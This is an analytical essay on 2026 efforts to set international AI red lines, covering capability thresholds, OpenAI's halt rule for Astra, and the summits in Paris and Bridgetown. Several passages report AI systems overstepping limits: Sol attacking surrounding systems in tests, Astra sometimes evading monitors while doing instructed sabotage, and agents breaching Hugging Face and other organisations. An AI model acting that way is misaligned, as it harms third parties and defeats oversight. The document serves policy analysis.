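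The next step is to choose a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with those tools, 20% could do it with the AI models already on sale, and 22% could do it with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only two to what current models allow, so under a current baseline its developer could argue that it facilitates hardly anything. A treaty with a moving baseline could allow a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

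The drafter must also decide whether to judge the model with its safeguards on or off. The companies' ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 with protections against biological misuse, and gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. If the treaty applied to the product as sold, an inspector would have to decide how many times to try to break the safeguards and how many successes to tolerate. The line discussed in London would forbid responses containing information that "can assist malicious actors" in developing CBRN weapons. Under a literal reading, a single correct answer to a dangerous chemistry question would breach it.

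| Meaning of "facilitate" | Effect on models on sale in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gives any information that could help someone make such a weapon | Bans nearly every general-purpose model |
| Could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, with safeguards off | Bans Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, with safeguards on | Depends on how hard the inspector tries to break the safeguards |
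| Could help experts make a new kind of weapon, or replace those experts | Bans none of these models, by their developers' own assessments |

Even after all these choices, how the tests are scored could change the result. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill to decide whether Astra could help novices, and compared its scores with those of human experts. Astra scored above the pass mark on virology problems (56% against 31%) and on errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (48% against 36%). It scored below the pass mark on errors in published procedures (41% against 54%). On the fourth test, which covers practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, Astra scored 63% against a pass mark of 80%. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%.

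Counting refusals this way is cautious, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. It also means Astra passed three of the four tests instead of two. A treaty that banned models passing a majority of the tests would therefore ban Astra under one scoring rule and allow it under the other. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may no longer be informative and is considering retiring them. It also says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

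The definition of the higher level has already changed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic changed the description of its threshold for novel weapons from significantly helping threat actors to replacing scarce human experts. The commentator considers this a weakening, because the new threshold is harder to reach, and notes that Anthropic's system card called it a clarification. In the next system card, *Claude Fable 5*, which covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the earlier description, as the commentary gives it, Mythos 5 may well have crossed the threshold.

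Outsiders struggle to check such a judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence and noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. An international inspectorate would need either access to the unpublished evidence or experts to repeat the evaluations.

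A government could still draft the ban by choosing the second meaning in the table, fixing the baseline at 2021 and counting refusals as successes. But it would then be proposing to ban products that American companies sell to millions of people, and some governments that had agreed to the original sentence would object.

### A critical threshold and the duty to halt

The FAQ's red line on cyberattacks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. The FAQ cites OpenAI's rule on halting development as a red line that a company has already begun to implement. OpenAI first had to apply that rule in August and September 2026.

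Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has critical cyber capability if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems, the trigger that Segerie quoted to Habryka. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

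OpenAI's announcements show what it did as Astra approached the level:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capability. OpenAI introduced stricter security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet comply with it.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
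- On 28 August, the company restarted that run.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as its first critical model in cybersecurity. The same announcement concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".
- On 3 September, OpenAI began to release it.

The company did slow down, and says the cost was considerable. But it attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. In response to the finding of possible critical capability, it stopped only the work that fell short of the new security standards and continued compliant training and evaluation.

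*Path to Astra* does not quote the halt rule or describe any of the pauses as the halt that the rule requires. It argues instead that the safeguards deal with two dangers, one of which is that malicious people could use Astra for attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems also check for misuse, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to advanced cyber functions.

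The other danger is that Astra itself could act without authorisation. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop Astra when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised.

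Another judge could look at the same evidence and refuse permission. The model refused 91.5% of these deliberately difficult requests, so 8.5% got past it. If ten independent attempts each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59%. The detection systems should lower that figure, but an inspector would want to know by how much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

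Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how one reads it. A lenient reader would say that the controls only had to be "specified", and that OpenAI arguably met this condition for continuing immediately, because it set out stricter controls in the same announcement that raised the possibility of critical capability. A strict reader would say that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until the controls were in place and tested. Readers could also disagree about what triggered the rule. If only the formal finding of 1 September counted, OpenAI had already restarted its largest run by the time the rule applied.

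OpenAI deserves some credit for how it applied the threshold. Its expert assessments describe attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and a company looking for an excuse could have claimed that these were not "many" systems. OpenAI instead published a finding that gave grounds for tighter controls on its own product. The threshold therefore worked reasonably well despite the vague word "many", and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the company had to do next.

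Governments could therefore adopt OpenAI's definition of critical capability word for word and still disagree about Astra. One might want to stop its training, another to allow training but forbid release, and a third to allow release once an independent body had tested the safeguards. The FAQ does not settle this, because the duty to halt that it cites would stop development, while its own phrase "uncontrolled release" would allow a company to sell a critical model under controls. OpenAI chose to release with safeguards and judged those safeguards itself.

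The company can also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as its models approached the threshold. Recent experience had exposed dangers during training that the existing policy did not fully cover, so OpenAI had reason to revise it. But an agreement that relied on companies' own frameworks, as the Global Call suggests, would have to specify which version applies.

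### Fewer states for more concrete principles

Governments have faced a similar choice over military AI. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles. About 60 countries had endorsed each of the more modest texts from the 2023 and 2024 summits. All three texts were non-binding.

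Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the view that support shrinks as a text becomes more specific. The new principles went further than general statements of responsibility, for example by encouraging clear chains of command and the exchange of information about national oversight, but they included no numerical limits or inspections.

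Other delegates gave Reuters a different explanation, saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. The United States had endorsed the two earlier texts but did not endorse this one, and neither did China. A country that depends on American protection might have declined to sign regardless of how the principles were worded.

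The figures can't separate these explanations, because both the text and the politics had changed since 2024. A vaguer text from the same month offers a comparison. India's technology minister hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration of the Delhi AI summit, so he at least did not think the tension had made governments unwilling to sign anything on AI. However, the Delhi summit was not about armed forces, on which governments are more cautious. A better test would be to ask the countries that endorsed in 2024 but not in 2026 which of the 20 principles they objected to. If most could not name one, the transatlantic explanation would become much more likely.

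### Who signs a more specific text

The Statement on Superintelligence names something to ban, yet it collected more than 100,000 signatures within days, while the Global Call had a little over 300 individual signatories after ten months. These totals don't show whether naming a limit drives people away, because anyone could sign the statement online, while the organisers of the Global Call accept only prominent people and organisations.

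Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mary Robinson signed both the Global Call and the statement, so the statement's specific demand did not put off some of the Global Call's best-known supporters. The statement's signatories also include people on opposite sides of American politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

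The Global Call has particularly strong support in organisations that a strict limit would affect. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, as well as Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These signatories can support a rule of unknown strictness more comfortably than a ban on developing superintelligence, which some of the companies openly aim to build. A specific text may therefore lose developers' support while keeping broad support among the public, although differences in the two campaigns' organisers, contacts and recruitment methods may also help explain who signed each one.

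People can interpret even a named ban differently. When the statement came out, Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Others signed because they wanted a ban. Similarly, DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) summarised one result of the 2024 Beijing meeting as a ban on self-improving and self-duplicating AI. But the scientists' text allows both with explicit human approval, and much of the bargaining would be over that condition.

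### Surveys on specific limits

Opinion surveys usually find large majorities for limits on AI. CeSIA's French poll asked about dangerous uses and capabilities in general. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about something closer to a specific limit, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. This figure combines supporters of a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology after adequate tests, so it doesn't show how many would support either rule alone.

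Experts agree most clearly on procedures. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that the leading laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities and allow third-party audits. This supports putting tests into an agreement, but the experts did not have to choose the score at which a model fails.

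Pollsters have asked more directly about autonomous weapons than about any of the FAQ's other proposed bans. An Ipsos survey in 28 countries, published in 2021, found that 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already shown in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that such opposition depends on the circumstances. He argued that earlier polls had asked Americans about these weapons without context, so he gave respondents different scenarios. They became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them too, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. A ban would have to hold in these same circumstances. The study covered only American opinion, and governments don't always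 follow opinion, but it suggests that majority support for a ban in the abstract can shrink once people learn what they would have to give up.

### Why vagueness can attract support

Research on elections helps explain why a text that leaves its content undefined can collect signatures. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling used survey experiments to test the effect of vagueness. Americans chose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom took an exact position on a policy scale while others gave only a range. Because the researchers assigned the positions, they could compare reactions to exact and vague candidates without interference from the other differences between real politicians.

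On average, vagueness did not repel voters, and it attracted some. In contests without party labels, it appealed to people who did not mind risk or were unsure of their own views. Vagueness helped candidates even more when voters saw party labels. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their position, but did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

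Vagueness can hurt or help a candidate, depending on how a voter weighs large misses and what the voter assumes about her position. Suppose a voter's ideal position is 0, one candidate stands at exactly 2, and another says only that she is between 1 and 3. If the voter thinks 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the average distance is 2 for both candidates, so a voter who cares only about average distance is indifferent. A voter who especially dislikes large misses might square the distances. The average is then 4 for the exact candidate and (1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.7, for the vague one, so the voter prefers the exact candidate. But if the vague candidate belongs to the voter's own party and the voter assumes she is really at 1, the voter prefers her under either method.

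Supporters of AI regulation may assume that the Global Call shares their priorities, as voters do with a candidate from their own party. Someone who wants to halt self-improving AI can assume that the eventual agreement will include a halt, and someone who mainly wants to protect children can assume that it will cover that. This would explain the broad list of signatories even if the organisers were honest, which Habryka had doubts about.

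The voters in the experiment are an imperfect comparison for governments. They made a single choice about imaginary candidates and did not have to negotiate with one another afterwards, whereas governments employ lawyers to look for the least favourable reading of a text and can demand changes before they agree. The experiment also did not measure what happens when a vague candidate later takes an exact position. It therefore supports Segerie's belief that leaving out limits helped him gather signatories, but offers little evidence of how many would stay once diplomats had written the limits.

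### Harder bargaining over terms that will last

The political scientist James Fearon explained why states might resist exact terms most when they expect those terms to matter. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will give in. They then have to enforce the deal, usually through the threat of retaliation against cheating.

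Earlier theorists had emphasised that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, since the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating. Fearon accepted this for the second phase but argued that caring about the future can make the first phase harder. If a deal will last a long time, a slightly better version of it is worth more, so states have more reason to delay agreement to get it.

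Suppose two governments both want a limit on self-replicating AI. One prefers a threshold of 5% and the other 30%, and each would gain 1 unit a year if its own figure were adopted instead of the other's. Each would lose 2 units from a year of deadlock, mostly through criticism at home. Each believes that if it holds out for a year, there is a 50% chance the other will give in.

If the two governments expect the agreement to last only two years, holding out has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1 × 2, or 1 unit. That is less than the 2 units a government would lose by holding out, so it would do better to accept the other's figure. If they expect the agreement to last 20 years, the expected gain rises to 10, and both hold out. But if the agreement will nominally last 20 years and each government sees only a 10% chance that anybody will enforce it, the expected gain falls back to 1. A government can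 then accept almost any figure, because the figure will probably never bind it.

The Global Call demands robust enforcement before anyone has proposed a limit. On Fearon's argument, a government that expects enforcement will bargain harder over every number and definition, because each concession could restrict its companies for years. This makes the fifteen-month deadline harder to meet. If governments did agree on time, they might have found common ground, or they might have stopped expecting enforcement.

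If campaigners proposed specific limits earlier, states would have just as much reason to fight over them as over limits drafted by diplomats. But it would be clear sooner which governments objected and to what, while there was still time to look for an exchange, such as access to technology in return for inspections.

However, Oran Young, a scholar of international environmental agreements, suggested that lasting rules can be easier to negotiate because states don't know how the rules will affect them in the distant future. A government unsure whether its companies will be ahead in ten years has some reason to prefer a rule that treats leaders and followers fairly. This reasoning may apply to Japan or Canada, but it is less likely to persuade the United States and China, whose companies lead now and whose governments can see what they would lose next year under a strict limit.

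Negotiators can also lower the stakes. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that an agreement is easier to reach and more durable if it lets a state temporarily suspend its duties, provided the state accepts some penalty. An AI agreement could do something similar by requiring governments to review each threshold every two years, so that losing the first argument would matter less. But the harms that some red lines are meant to prevent may be irreversible. A government can raise a tariff for a year and lower it again, but a year's exemption from a ban on uncontrolled self-replication might defeat the ban's purpose.

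## What happened after AI calls and pledges that set a date

A date could make governments agree sooner, even if the call leaves its content open. Economists have tested how deadlines affect bargaining, and their results can now be compared with three AI cases: a company pledge due in February 2025, a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons with a 2026 target, and the Global Call itself.

### Deadlines in bargaining experiments

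In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker examined experiments in which pairs of strangers negotiated anonymously through computers. Each pair had about ten minutes to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, and got nothing if time ran out. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a cash prize. The experimenters varied the size of the prizes and what the players knew about them.

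Agreements clustered just before the deadline, many in the final seconds, although the players could have agreed much earlier. Some pairs waited too long and got nothing. Changing the prizes or the players' information clearly affected how they divided the tickets, but had much less effect on when they agreed.

The threat of getting nothing gives players a strong reason to settle by the deadline. Suppose two players can split 100 equally now, but one considers holding out for 60 and thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will give in at the deadline. If failure destroys the prize, holding out is worth an average of 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is less than the 50 on offer. If they would instead split the prize equally a month later, holding out is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57, so the same player should hold out.

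Governments that miss the end-of-2026 deadline can keep talking in 2027, and a government that wants no limits gains from every extra month. Campaigners set the date, so no government broke a promise by ignoring it.

Embarrassment can replace a formal penalty. It should work best on a named party that has promised something easy to deliver and easy for outsiders to check.

### The Seoul commitments

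At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

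In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025. The date doesn't explain all twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published in early February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened. This clustering resembles the laboratory results, although these companies faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

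Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from METR's list. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later signed the Global Call.

Setting a date did not guarantee a finished document either. xAI published a draft that applied only to systems it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline, in May 2025, and published the new document in August.

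The companies also chose different kinds of threshold:

- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from harmful outcomes. If a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out one of the listed catastrophes, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company stops development.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, sets a limit on answers. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons.
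- Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a general test of skill in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024). A score above 50% on a public programming test would trigger a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

A model that knows how to make a biological weapon but refuses 97% of restricted questions would satisfy xAI's limit. But it could also reach Anthropic's CB-1 level, which depends on what the model could do without safeguards. These thresholds are therefore as hard to merge as the companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

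Governments set themselves a similar task for the same date. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks and to develop proposals for discussion around the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. No single government could be said to have failed, because the governments had promised only to work together on proposals, whereas each company had promised its own document.

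Companies that met the date could still change their frameworks later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

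That condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control, since the promise did not depend on what competitors were doing. It also supports the Global Call's argument for an international agreement. If one company will stop only when it is well ahead, a rule that also binds its competitors could remove its reason to continue.

Anthropic kept two specific limits at some cost in early 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines cites Anthropic's refusal to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. Anthropic had set no date for these restrictions, but it had written down what they prohibited, so it was obvious when a customer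 wanted to remove them.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 target

António Guterres's proposal on lethal autonomous weapons had much more content than the Global Call. In 2023 he recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats knew the treaty's purpose, though they would still have had to define human control and decide how to verify it.

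They also had a forum, a working schedule and broad support. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. These conferences take place about every five years, so Guterres's date matched one already on the diplomats' calendar. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

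The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to prevent a mandate.

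Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The target had become less clear by then. The Los Angeles Times describes it in one passage as a hope for a binding deal in 2026, and in another as a deadline for launching negotiations. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty in 2026. Weeks before the end of that year, and three days after the Geneva talks ended, he told the Security Council that states should urgently launch negotiations on a binding instrument, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

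Defining what a weapons agreement would cover did not get it concluded on time. This is evidence against the view that the Global Call would have met its deadline if its organisers had named their limits. But agreement on weapons is hard to reach because the states that have to consent are also the ones building them. A limit on what companies may sell could meet less resistance.

Defining the content did make the failure easier to understand. Anyone can see which proposal failed, which seven countries made it and who blocked it, and campaigners can now try to move the talks to a forum without a veto. The Global Call had given no government a particular limit to refuse.

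### The Global Call's route through 2026

The Global Call's FAQ sets out several complementary steps leading up to the end of 2026. None of these steps produced red lines.

| Step in the FAQ | What the organisers suggested | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of willing states | Take red lines to the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group | Statements by groups of leaders in September and November, neither with a list of red lines |
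| UN scientific panel | Publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | A brief in November on building countries' AI capacity |
| Delhi summit, February | Endorse initial red lines | A declaration of broad, voluntary aims |
| Geneva dialogue, July | Summarise a set of red lines in an outcome document | A first meeting with wide participation, but no known list of red lines |
| General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement, by December | Invite or launch treaty negotiations | Neither had publicly appeared |

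The organisers had hoped that governments would use the Delhi summit to turn the companies' Seoul commitments into shared thresholds. The host called the summit's seven working groups "chakras", and CeSIA described the summit as "seven chakras and zero constraint". CeSIA called for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

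The UN's bodies existed by 2026 but worked on other subjects. The scientific panel's brief, released the day before the Bridgetown summit in November, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, as allAfrica (2026) reported. This is a real safety problem, but the brief is very different from the one on red lines that the FAQ proposed.

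Guterres later praised the Geneva dialogue for its reach, since 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. A first meeting of that kind was unlikely to settle a list of prohibitions. At the end of July, the organisers' FAQ still listed Geneva among upcoming opportunities and included no result from it.

Two of the other signs of progress in the FAQ are modest but real. UNESCO set up a working group on red lines within its network of civil society organisations and academics, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* recognised red lines as an emerging idea in governance. Under developments since the launch, the FAQ also claims that leaders including China's Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have supported binding international guardrails, but Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch. Vance's inclusion is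 hard to reconcile with the White House's repeated rejection of global governance of AI.

### The positions of the United States and China

Any agreement on frontier AI depends heavily on the United States and China, but neither signed the main multilateral statements of autumn 2026. The REAIM summit on military AI in February had already ended without their endorsement.

Within the United States, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He also promised never to "stifle" AI.

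The accord lacks most of what the Global Call requested because it is national and voluntary and contains no agreed list of prohibitions. It does partly settle who checks the companies, which the Global Call leaves open. An auditor who finds that a company ignored its own controls could report it to the board. But if the company's controls allow a dangerous release, the auditor has no common limit to apply.

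China's position is less clear. It proposed a world AI organisation in 2025, so it does not reject all international AI institutions. It may prefer institutions it helped design to texts other governments drafted.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than with everyone else. Besides the hotline for AI emergencies, they agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI, which the American side called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American side said the next exchange was due by November. These talks may eventually matter more than any multilateral text, but they have no public list of limits and no connection to the end-of-2026 deadline.

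### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The September statement by 22 political leaders is the closest thing to a reply from the governments the Global Call addressed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the President of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the signatories represent twenty countries and the Commission. France, which held the G7 presidency, did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out.

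The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise.
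- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Each request is weaker than it looks. The signatories address their request for mandatory testing to companies, but a company can't legally compel itself to run tests. Only the legislatures and governments of the signatories' own countries could make the tests mandatory, and the statement doesn't commit them to do so.

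The wording on the institution is even weaker, because a government can "explore" creating something by holding a meeting or commissioning a report, and then decide against it. The thresholds have no numbers or subjects. The stated consequence of a model crossing one is that states convene, so even once the institution exists, it might respond to a dangerous model with another discussion. The leaders set no date for any of this.

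The Call for Control does not contain all six parts of a complete limit. It covers frontier models, favours independent evaluators and mentions thresholds without defining them, but it does not specify what developers must not do. The Global Call also had gaps, but it did ask for prohibitions and enforcement.

The signatories also had much more power than the campaigners. A group of Nobel laureates can only ask governments to negotiate, but the leaders of twenty countries could have submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly that same week. They addressed their request to UN member states, which included their own countries.

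On a more favourable reading, a prime minister who signs a public text has made it easier for officials to spend time on the subject, and other leaders can still join. "Explore" may also have been the strongest wording that countries as different as Germany, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates could accept in September. Diplomats often begin with such words and strengthen them later, but the text does not indicate when they would do so.

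### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed it at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already backed the Call for Control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters.

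ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments in full. Governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

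Besides accepting outside testing and promising a way to shut their systems down, developers agreed to disclose known risks and strengthen their internal oversight.

The shutdown duty is the closest governments came in 2026 to endorsing one of the campaign's examples. The campaign's FAQ includes a "termination principle", a ban on developing AI systems that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose meaningful control. A company that keeps its Paris promise would partly comply with that ban. But the promise does not specify how quickly the mechanism must work, whether it must still work on copies that have spread to other computers, or what happens to a company without one. It also binds only the companies that volunteered.

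The French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, which had started the Global Call, said the text lacked effective means of enforcement.

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles as a condition of access to markets. Under that rule, a company that refused would lose customers, much as a player who missed the experimental deadline lost the prize. Governments would first have to adopt the rule and word the principles precisely enough for a customs officer or regulator to apply them.

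### Bridgetown and a new date

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to "develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He wanted independent and credible oversight to support the framework.

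Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he announced a weaker call, for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, allAfrica reported. A government that opens talks in October 2027 would meet this request but almost certainly not the other. The autonomous-weapons target was similarly ambiguous between finishing an instrument and starting to negotiate one.

Guterres listed what the framework should include:

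- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support for countries that need help to apply all this.

Negotiators would still have to write the rules for most of these items. For example, under common approaches to testing, two laboratories would run the same test on a model, but governments would still have to decide what score should keep the model off the market. Guterres also did not specify that the framework should be a treaty. A set of principles that each country applies in its own way would fit his words, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he told the summit he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model.

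The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, was mostly about development. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that poorer countries could share. For many of those countries, these requests were probably more urgent than a limit on models they do not build.

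Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the text as a political appeal without firm financial commitments and found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. It added that the UN had not intended the meeting, which had more than 250 participants, to produce uniform global rules. Guterres may therefore have been starting a process rather than failing to finish one. But he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to work toward a date he set.

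Prime Minister Mia Mottley, the host, made the most specific demand in Bridgetown. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this as a condition of sale. A small country could write such a clause into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, but a supplier that did not need the Barbadian market could refuse to sell.

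Governments therefore largely responded to one procedural demand by making others. Campaigners asked governments to reach an agreement, the September signatories asked UN members to explore an institution, and the Secretary-General asked member states to develop or discuss a framework. The Paris Call is a partial exception, because it contains some identifiable duties for companies. But the date moved from the end of 2026 to about November 2027, and the prohibitions central to the Global Call were left out.

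### The campaign and the security incidents

The governments did act, though not towards red lines, and the campaign may have contributed. The other obvious explanation is that AI systems broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

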